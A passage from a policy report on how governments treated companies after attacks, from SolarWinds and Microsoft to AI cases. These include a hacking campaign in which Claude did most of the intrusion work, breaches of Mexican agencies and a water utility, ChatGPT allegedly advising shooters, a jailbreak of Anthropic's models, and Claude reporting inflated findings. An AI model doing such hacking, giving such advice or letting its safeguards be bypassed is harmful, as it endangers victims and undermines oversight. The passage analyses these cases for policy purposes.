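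This is what the partnership view predicts, but other technology companies had quietly been asking the NSA for help with their security for years before the attack led Google to do the same. James Lewis, a security expert in Washington, said it was "not unusual" for people to ask the agency to look at their code, according to IAPP's *Google, NSA collaborate on cyber attacks* (2010).

It's also hard to say how well the arrangement worked. The privacy group EPIC sued for Google's communications with the NSA about the attack, and the agency refused to say whether it had any. An appeals court upheld the refusal in May 2012, ruling that any answer could reveal what the NSA considered a threat to government systems, according to Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. Center v. National Security Agency* (2012). The relationship worsened in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the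 NSA had been secretly tapping the links between Google's data centers abroad.

The comparison with misuse fails because Google was the main victim. In the hospital case, the developer would be asking the NSA for help with an attack on someone else, which its own product had made easier.

### SolarWinds and FireEye

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that organizations used to monitor their computer networks. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers added malicious code to an Orion update, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers then went further into the networks of at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

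FireEye, a cybersecurity company, was one of the victims. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and the investigation eventually led them to Orion. FireEye disclosed the theft of its own hacking tools on December 8, 2020, and the Orion attack five days later. It also published instructions that other victims could use to find the malicious code in their networks. None of the agencies had found the intrusion, and senators praised FireEye at a hearing in February 2021.

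FireEye had worked with the government long before this. It owned Mandiant, an investigations company that, according to Harris, had shared its findings on Chinese hackers with the Defense Department after the Google attack. In August 2021, CISA chose FireEye as one of the first members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which companies and agencies work together to plan their response to cyberattacks. Google bought Mandiant for $5.4 billion the following year.

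SolarWinds fared much worse. On the night of December 13, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion. Lawmakers later asked about a company password, "solarwinds123", that had been visible on the internet, and executives blamed an intern. Nobody has shown that the hackers used it. The company paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused SolarWinds and its security chief of hiding security weaknesses from investors. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

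Agencies could use SolarWinds' Orion software again after installing a clean version and meeting CISA's conditions, and the company still has federal customers. The lasting changes applied to the whole industry. An executive order in May 2021 called for the government to set stricter security standards for the software it buys and to require suppliers, by contract, to report cyber incidents. It also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, to investigate major attacks.

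Of the five cases, SolarWinds comes closest to an attack through a company's product. But the Russians had to break into SolarWinds and alter Orion before they could use it, whereas people who misuse an AI model use what the developer sells to everyone, so SolarWinds could more justifiably call itself a victim. However, a developer can watch how people use a hosted model, an advantage SolarWinds lacked because it could not see what hackers did inside its customers' networks.

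### Microsoft and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to get into the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. When someone logs in to an online email service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that opens their mailbox, and signs it with a secret key to show that it is genuine. The hackers used Microsoft's key to sign tokens they had made themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reconstructs the attack.

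Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for company and agency accounts too. Microsoft never found out how the hackers got it.

The State Department discovered the attack on June 15 with an alert it had written itself, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which searched logs for unusual access to mailboxes. Microsoft provided those logs only to customers who paid for a more expensive license, so a customer with the ordinary license might not have noticed the attack.

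The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also criticized the company for leaving a mistaken explanation of the theft on its website for six months. The most damaging evidence was that Google, Amazon and Oracle had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt the system that checks users' identities after a 2009 attack that security researchers link to the same hackers. This made it hard for Microsoft to argue that no company could stop such skilled attackers. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if its rivals' safeguards had blocked the technique that got past its own.

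Microsoft cooperated fully with the Board, but it could not immediately tell the government everything it knew. Laws and contracts limited what it could reveal about victims without their consent, and at one point Microsoft recommended that officials get a warrant. The FBI received the list of affected American accounts on July 10, more than three weeks after the State Department raised the alarm. An AI developer with innocent customers' data in its logs could be similarly delayed in sharing information with the government.

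Microsoft mostly suffered embarrassment. The Board could recommend changes but not order them. It advised Microsoft to consider delaying new features until it had improved security, and urged all cloud companies to stop charging extra for basic security logs. Microsoft had already begun to offer more logs for free, and in 2024 it tied part of its executives' pay to security. At a congressional hearing that June, its president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every failing the report described.

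Microsoft's federal business continued. In September 2025, the General Services Administration announced a new agreement with the company that would give many federal employees its AI assistant free for up to a year. The agency expected the discounts to save $3.1 billion in the first year. By then the Cyber Safety Review Board had no members, because the Trump administration had dismissed them all in January.

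Microsoft is harder to replace than most suppliers because millions of federal employees use its email and office software, and switching them to other products would take years. Agencies can switch AI models more easily, so a developer that got a similar report should expect less patience.

### What separated winners from losers

| Company | Part in the attack | Who found the attack | Could officials replace it? | Government work afterwards |
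|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argenbright | Ran some of the checkpoints | Not applicable | Yes, within months | Lost |
| BioPort | None, but sold the vaccine | Not applicable | Not for years | Grew |
| Google | Victim | Google | Not a major issue | New agreement with the NSA |
| SolarWinds | Attackers altered its product | FireEye | Yes, with some effort | Interrupted, then resumed |
| FireEye | Victim | FireEye | Yes, but it had rare skills | Closer ties |
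| Microsoft | Attackers used its key | State Department | Only over many years | Continued |

Google and FireEye found the attacks themselves and had better relations with the government afterward. Both companies were also victims, so it's unclear how much of the goodwill came from finding the attacks, though trying hard to find an attack first is good advice for a developer anyway. SolarWinds and Microsoft learned of the attacks from someone else and got much more of the blame, but they kept their government customers. This suggests that finding the attack affects a company's reputation more than its contracts.

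Contracts seem to depend more on whether officials could replace the company. Argenbright and BioPort both had bad records before the autumn of 2001, and both faced calls for the government to take over their work. Argenbright was replaceable and lost all its work, while BioPort survived because nobody else could do its job. SolarWinds fits this pattern less well, since competitors sold similar software and agencies had already switched Orion off, but installing a clean version was probably cheaper than moving to another product.

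Selling a remedy also helps. BioPort's vaccine and FireEye's investigators were both in demand after the attacks. Even a company that shares the blame can profit this way. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft, whose own weaknesses had helped the Russian hackers in 2020, responded by offering agencies free security upgrades for a limited time. Many agencies then paid to keep them.

Most of the companies that did well had worked with the government before the attack, so some of their later success would probably have come anyway. BioPort's contracts with the Pentagon dated from 1998. In September 2001, before anyone knew about the letters, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had rejected the advice to cut back on its vaccine. The civilian stockpile and the timing of Google's agreement with the NSA are harder to explain without the attacks.

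A frontier developer would have some of these companies' advantages. The developer in the hospital case found the attack itself, as Google did, and sells tools for defense, as FireEye did. But like Argenbright, it has competitors ready to take over much of its government work. Unlike the attackers in these six companies' cases, the hospital attackers used the developer's product much as it was sold.

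## What followed the attacks carried out with Claude and ChatGPT?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to break into companies and government agencies. Unlike the attackers in the SolarWinds and Microsoft cases, these hackers had accounts for the product they misused.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 13, 2025) attributes the break-ins to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers got into a handful of them.

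The hackers chose the targets. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in. People also decided when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, basing this partly on requests that came at several per second, far faster than anyone could type. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

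Over ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the campaign had spread, closed accounts as it found them, notified victims and shared information with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its filters that detect hacking and began building a system to catch such attacks earlier. Anthropic said it kept releasing models that could do this because defenders need the same abilities, and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyze the enormous amount of data the case produced.

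### How Congress responded

On November 26, three Republican leaders of the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee (2025)), they credited "the central role Anthropic plays" in detecting and disrupting the activity. They wrote that the campaign shows what Chinese hackers can do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse". Both descriptions favor Anthropic. The company had disclosed the attack first, so its report was the first account of it, and the committee had little else to go on. Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite that report, and the other cites a newspaper article.

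CyberScoop's *Congress calls on Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese Claude espionage campaign* reports that the committee commended Anthropic for coming forward and invited the heads of Google Cloud and the security company Quantum Xchange to the same hearing. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, focused on China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* reports that he had been pushing for companies and the government to share more information, and that he said human response times alone could not counter "machine-speed cyber aggression".

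A second letter came on December 2 from Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican. They wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, rather than Anthropic. In the letter, released by Senator Hassan's office (2025), they asked which agencies were responding, how those agencies were helping Anthropic and the victims, and how Cairncross's office would work with AI companies to limit such attacks. Their questions suggest that they expected the government and Anthropic to work together.

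The senators' question about when Anthropic first told the government could still have embarrassed the company. Anthropic's report mentions contact with the authorities during the ten-day investigation but does not give the date of the first contact. Under the 24-hour reporting rule that Ortega proposes, that date would determine whether the company had broken the law.

The hearing on December 17 was less friendly than the letters. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified. CyberScoop's *Policymakers grapple with fallout from Chinese AI-enabled hack* reports that some members pressed him on why Anthropic took two weeks to identify the attackers. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, could hardly believe how easily the attackers got past the safeguards, and thought that suspicious requests should raise "an instant flag". Graham replied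 that the attackers were sophisticated and well funded. Anthropic had told CyberScoop earlier that it finds malicious users mostly by monitoring their behavior, not through guardrails inside the model. Patterns of behavior take time to emerge, which may explain part of the delay.

*The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* is an account of the hearing by Lee, an executive at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Lee considers two weeks fast for an attack that was so hard to detect, but adds that an automated attacker can do a great deal in that time. He also points out that the attackers did their early research inside Anthropic's systems, where the victims' own security teams could not see it. This supports the partnership view, because the developer may be the only one able to give a warning at that stage of an attack.

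Graham also used the hearing to call for faster testing of models by companies and government bodies such as NIST, and for a ban on selling powerful computer chips to China. At the end, the chairman asked each of the four witnesses what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA should put first. Graham and Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, chose sharing information about threats. Lee calls this the consensus, although the other two witnesses named modernization and protecting data in transit. The 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such information was about to expire, and Representative Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on one of the two subcommittees, wanted Congress to extend it for ten years.

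### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Some security experts wanted technical details that would help other organizations prepare. FireEye had published instructions for finding the Orion hackers' code, but Anthropic's report contains nothing comparable. The report also doesn't explain how Anthropic concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic may have had good reasons to keep its evidence private, but much of the goodwill in Congress depended on that conclusion.

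Others doubted that Claude had worked so independently. Andy Piazza of the security company Palo Alto Networks told CyberScoop that AI lowers the skill attackers need but has not led to new kinds of attack. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a startup that uses AI to find software flaws, said that a model's independence varies greatly with the task and that human feedback is often critical. Anthropic's estimate could be right and still mislead, because it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how important that work was. The people who built the attack system and chose the targets may have done 10 percent of the work, but the attack could not have happened without them.

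Lee reports that the hackers stepped in only four to six times during the whole campaign. That seems too low, because Anthropic reports that people approved the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final theft. Several successful intrusions would have required more than six such decisions, so the figure probably describes a single intrusion.

These doubts don't seem to have affected how officials treated Anthropic. There is no public sign that it lost or gained government work because of the campaign. Three months after the disclosure, Claude was still the only model in the military's classified systems, under arrangements that predated the attack. The government expanded its testing of new models in 2026, but mainly in response to Mythos.

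### The breaches in Mexico

In late February 2026, the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that an unknown hacker had used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government. Claims Journal (2026) gave the first estimates, which were that the activity began in December and lasted about a month, and that the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the records presumably include companies, duplicates or people who have died.

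Gambit delayed its full report until April 10 to give the victims more time to respond, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. By then it had found that the campaign ran from late December to mid-February and reached at least nine public bodies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attacker also took over hundreds of internal systems. Live Science reports that the stolen data also included 15.5 million vehicle records, and attributes the theft to a small group, while the other two articles describe one person.

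Gambit found that the attacker combined AI with manual hacking, and the attacker breached several victims manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It is therefore unclear how much the attacker could have stolen without Claude or ChatGPT.

Anthropic investigated, closed the accounts and said that its latest model had better tools for disrupting such misuse. OpenAI said that the hacker had tried to break its rules and that its tools had refused, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with Gambit's full report, which describes heavy use of both companies' models during the campaign. The tools may have refused some requests and answered others.

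If the blame view is right, Anthropic should have been in more trouble this time than in November. An outside company broke the news, the theft was far larger, and it was the second such case in a few months. Engadget also pointed out that Anthropic had just dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.

Mexican officials mostly denied the reported breach. The tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed it, according to SC Media, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. An agency that denies a breach can't easily demand compensation for it. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) describes how the case put pressure on the authorities to improve their own security. Gambit had found at least 20 vulnerabilities, which officials had to explain.

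### The Monterrey water utility

One of the targets was Monterrey's water and drainage utility, which serves about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026. Dragos, which specializes in securing industrial equipment, joined the investigation to find out whether the attacker had also reached the systems that control the water.

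In an attack on a water utility in Mexico, Claude recognized, without being told to look for it, a server that connected the office network to the industrial equipment, then tried and failed to log in. Dragos examined 350 files and other traces of the attack, mostly AI-written scripts, and concluded that Claude had done most of the technical work, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026). But WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* notes that the models invented no new way of attacking industrial systems. WaterWorld also published a call for governments and utilities to put safeguards in place and use AI for defense.

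There is no public sign that Mexico or the United States punished either developer over these breaches or asked either for help. Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon when the news broke, so officials who wanted to criticize the company had a recent example of its model helping a criminal. But the Pentagon still complained that Claude had too many limits on military use, which is almost the opposite of complaining that its safeguards were weak.

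The investigation in Mexico also weakens the partnership view, which relies on the developer's logs. Gambit had recovered enough material to reconstruct the attack, and Dragos supplied the expertise on water systems. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* describes the case, which the two companies brought to light. The developers were not essential to the investigation, though they could probably have added to it.

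### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, a shooter killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Ten days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over posts about gun violence but had not told the police.

OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers had considered whether to contact the police. They decided the posts did not show "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for contacting them, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police*. The shooter then got around the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting, Fortune (2026) reports. The company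 has since changed its practice and says it would decide differently today.

The main accusation against OpenAI is therefore that it knew of a danger and kept quiet. The espionage campaign raised the opposite issue, since Anthropic took two weeks to find out what was going on but then told the authorities. A second accusation against OpenAI, over what ChatGPT told the shooter, followed later in the year. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), published in November, describes the conversations, and *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) summarizes allegations that the chatbot gave practical advice and took part in violent fantasies.

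**The federal government** reacted within days. Solomon summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, according to Global News' *OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting*. CFJC Today's *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* reports that ministers left the meeting disappointed and said they expected companies to report credible warning signs quickly. Solomon then met Sam Altman. They reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. CIPPIC also argues that restricting young people's access to chatbots, one of the ideas under discussion, would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behavior.

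By the end of April, Solomon was in no hurry to regulate. "Hard cases make bad laws," he said, adding that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was working to get access to OpenAI's safety protocols (Lethbridge News Now (2026)). Expert review of flagged chats and access to protocols both look a little like partnership, but the partner would be the police, and OpenAI would be agreeing under pressure. Many people also write about violence without planning any, and a duty to report with a low threshold would send police to some of their homes.

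**British Columbia** took a harder line. In March, Premier David Eby said that Altman had agreed to apologize publicly. The area's member of Parliament, Bob Zimmer, said this was not enough, Medicine Hat News (2026) reports. By September, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, was complaining in a statement from the Government of British Columbia (2026) that OpenAI had made "no meaningful efforts" to address the harm. Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby accused the company of walking away from mediation and called this inexcusable.

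The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, and other families filed suits in the United States in April (Michigan Public, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Thirty more people who were at the school or in the community joined them in September, bringing the total to 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The new complaints accuse executives of caring more about the company's image than about public safety (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

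The province and the local school district filed their own suit in San Francisco on September 21. They allege that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the complaint reads, referring to Canada's federal police (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked for dozens of the earlier suits to be dismissed, arguing that courts in British Columbia should hear them because the shooting involves the province's institutions, law and public policy, and because many of the witnesses and records are there.

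Sharma also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chats. A company has little reason to volunteer evidence to a government that is suing it, so blaming a developer can make it less useful to officials just when they want its help.

OpenAI may have to answer questions at an inquest as well as in court. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest into the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting, which will examine the role of AI and the shooter's access to weapons and mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

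### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later, after records of the suspect's ChatGPT conversations came out, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI. According to WPTV, he cited public safety, child protection and national security. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that he made it a criminal investigation on April 21, 2026.

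Uthmeier said the suspect had asked ChatGPT for practical advice before the shooting, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in a release from the Florida Attorney General's Office. OpenAI said its chatbot was "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

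It is unclear whether a company can commit a crime through what its chatbot tells a user. Florida sent OpenAI subpoenas about how it trains its models to handle threats, and Uthmeier said he was considering charges against the company itself, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). In September, he called for new laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products help people commit crimes (WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026)), which suggests he doubts existing laws are enough.

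Uthmeier sued OpenAI on June 1. On September 28, he asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that he argued OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology. Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, describes the request as part of the June case. The court does not appear to have ruled on it. If the court granted the request, a state court would be holding up the work of a company that supplies the Pentagon.

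In Florida, the state took action against OpenAI even though the suspect is alive and awaiting trial for murder. This suggests that a developer can be blamed even when someone else can be held responsible, which fits the results of Carro and Lagnado's experiment. The lack of anyone else to hold responsible could still explain some of the anger in Tumbler Ridge, where the shooter is dead.

### Scoring the cases

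None of the four cases is known to have brought a developer a new security contract or newly cleared staff. Nor is any developer known to have lost government work over one of them, or to have lost it to a rival. The cases differ on the remaining signs:

| Sign | Claude espionage campaign | Mexican breaches | Tumbler Ridge | Florida State University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | No known change | No known change | Canada sought access to safety protocols, not models | None |
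| Shared threat intelligence | Anthropic informed the authorities | None known | Talks about reporting users to police | None |
| Say in the rules | Anthropic testified and made requests | None | Talks with the federal minister | None |
| Forced withdrawal | None | None | None | State asked a court to restrict new models |
| Lawsuits | None known | None known | 37 claims, plus the province's suit | State suit and criminal investigation |
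| Mandatory licensing | None | None | None, and the minister held off on new rules | None, but the state wants outside guardrails |

The espionage campaign provides the strongest evidence for partnership, but only by a small margin. Anthropic would probably have informed the authorities whatever they thought of its safeguards, and testifying to Congress falls well short of shaping a law. The Mexican breaches provide almost no evidence for either view. Nearly all the evidence for the blame view comes from the shootings, even though ChatGPT only talked to the shooters, while Claude did much of the hacking itself.

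The officials who blamed OpenAI were different from those who buy from it or share secrets with it. OpenAI sent its letter about Tumbler Ridge to Solomon on February 26, 2026. The next day, the Pentagon amended its contract with OpenAI to let the company place engineers with military units. In September, OpenAI signed its agreement with Ukraine two days after British Columbia sued and five days before Florida asked a court to restrict the company's new models.

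## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models show?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's two newest models off the market over a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, although nobody had shown that an attacker had used it. By the end of the month, the models were coming back and Anthropic had promised to work more closely with the government. None of the attacks carried out with Claude or ChatGPT is known to have led officials to force a model off the market.

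### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release.

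Officials were already uneasy about who had access to the earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan also report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

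Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week when they found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

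According to Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down at 1 p.m. on June 12. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

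Two weeks of negotiations followed. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, as well as "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

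### Two accounts of the warning

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes an X post in which David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) adds details from officials and people close to Anthropic. Anthropic made its own case in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

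| Point in dispute | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Release of Fable 5 | Anthropic failed to "honor" the new executive order | Officials knew the date and approved the release |
| Warning on June 12 | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model | Officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
| Seriousness | The jailbreak opened up dangerous hacking abilities | The jailbreak was narrow, and weaker models could do the same |
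| Fixing the flaw | Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |

Some of these claims are compatible. Officials could have been content with the release on June 9 and alarmed two days later, because they heard about Amazon's finding in between. The complaint about Executive Order 14409 is odder, because cooperation under the order is voluntary.

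Anthropic resisted withdrawing the model. In its statement, the company objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow jailbreak, and Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. It is less clear whether he also refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic had a fix by the end of the month, so the argument was probably about how urgent the flaw was.

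Anthropic has published more evidence than the government about how serious the problem was. The company reports that several models weaker than Fable 5 found the same software flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do this too. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement did not mention the exploit code, but officials have not published an assessment that contradicts the results.

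Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If both statements are accurate, the order must have been based less on the quality of the safeguards than on what the model could do without them.

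Reports of Chinese access are harder to assess. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim came from this unnamed source, though it has sometimes been attributed to Sacks. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

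Fortune (2026) also notes a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Lutnick's letter referred only to a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That worry had some basis, because unauthorized outsiders had gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April. But no one has publicly shown that anyone used the jailbreak in an attack.

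### What security experts thought

Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings, which she considered ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. The letter argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the order would hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the letter had more than 40 signatures by June 14 and nearly 150 two days later.

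Security professionals use these models at work, so they have an interest in keeping them available, but they are also better placed than most people to judge whether a finding is dangerous. Their main argument is that other models could do the same. The developer in the hospital case would make this argument too. Here Anthropic had tests to support it, but the argument still did not persuade officials on June 12.

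Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. Jenkins concluded that the government should concentrate on stronger defenses. An official could equally conclude that the weaker models need better safeguards too, which developers would not like.

Others doubted that security was the real motive. CyberScoop reports that Senator Mark Warner said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Sacks denied that the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon had played any part. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating that his department had already thrown the company out "forever".

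### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the export-control bureau privately tell one company that it now needs a license. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications.

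The letter cited two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries. Lawyers have questioned three steps between these powers and the order:

1. **The model has to be controlled technology.** Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't say what the other item is.
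2. **Using the model has to count as exporting it.** A customer sends a request and gets an answer, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law didn't reach that far.
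3. **A risk involving some countries has to justify a ban on foreigners from all of them.** Mayer Brown calls this use of the military intelligence rule unprecedented.

The government's best reply on the second point is that a foreign company could copy the model's abilities through distillation, in effect taking the technology abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with ordinary software, which people can sometimes reverse-engineer to recover the source code. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners in the United States nevertheless exclude finished software. If laborious reverse engineering doesn't turn access into an export, distillation probably doesn't either.

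Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the order. He suggested that a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build a hacking tool. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter named the two models, not particular kinds of answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

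Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) questions why officials singled out Anthropic. Officials could have reduced speculation about their motives by publishing the threat and the steps a company would have to take, but they did not do so while the order was in force.

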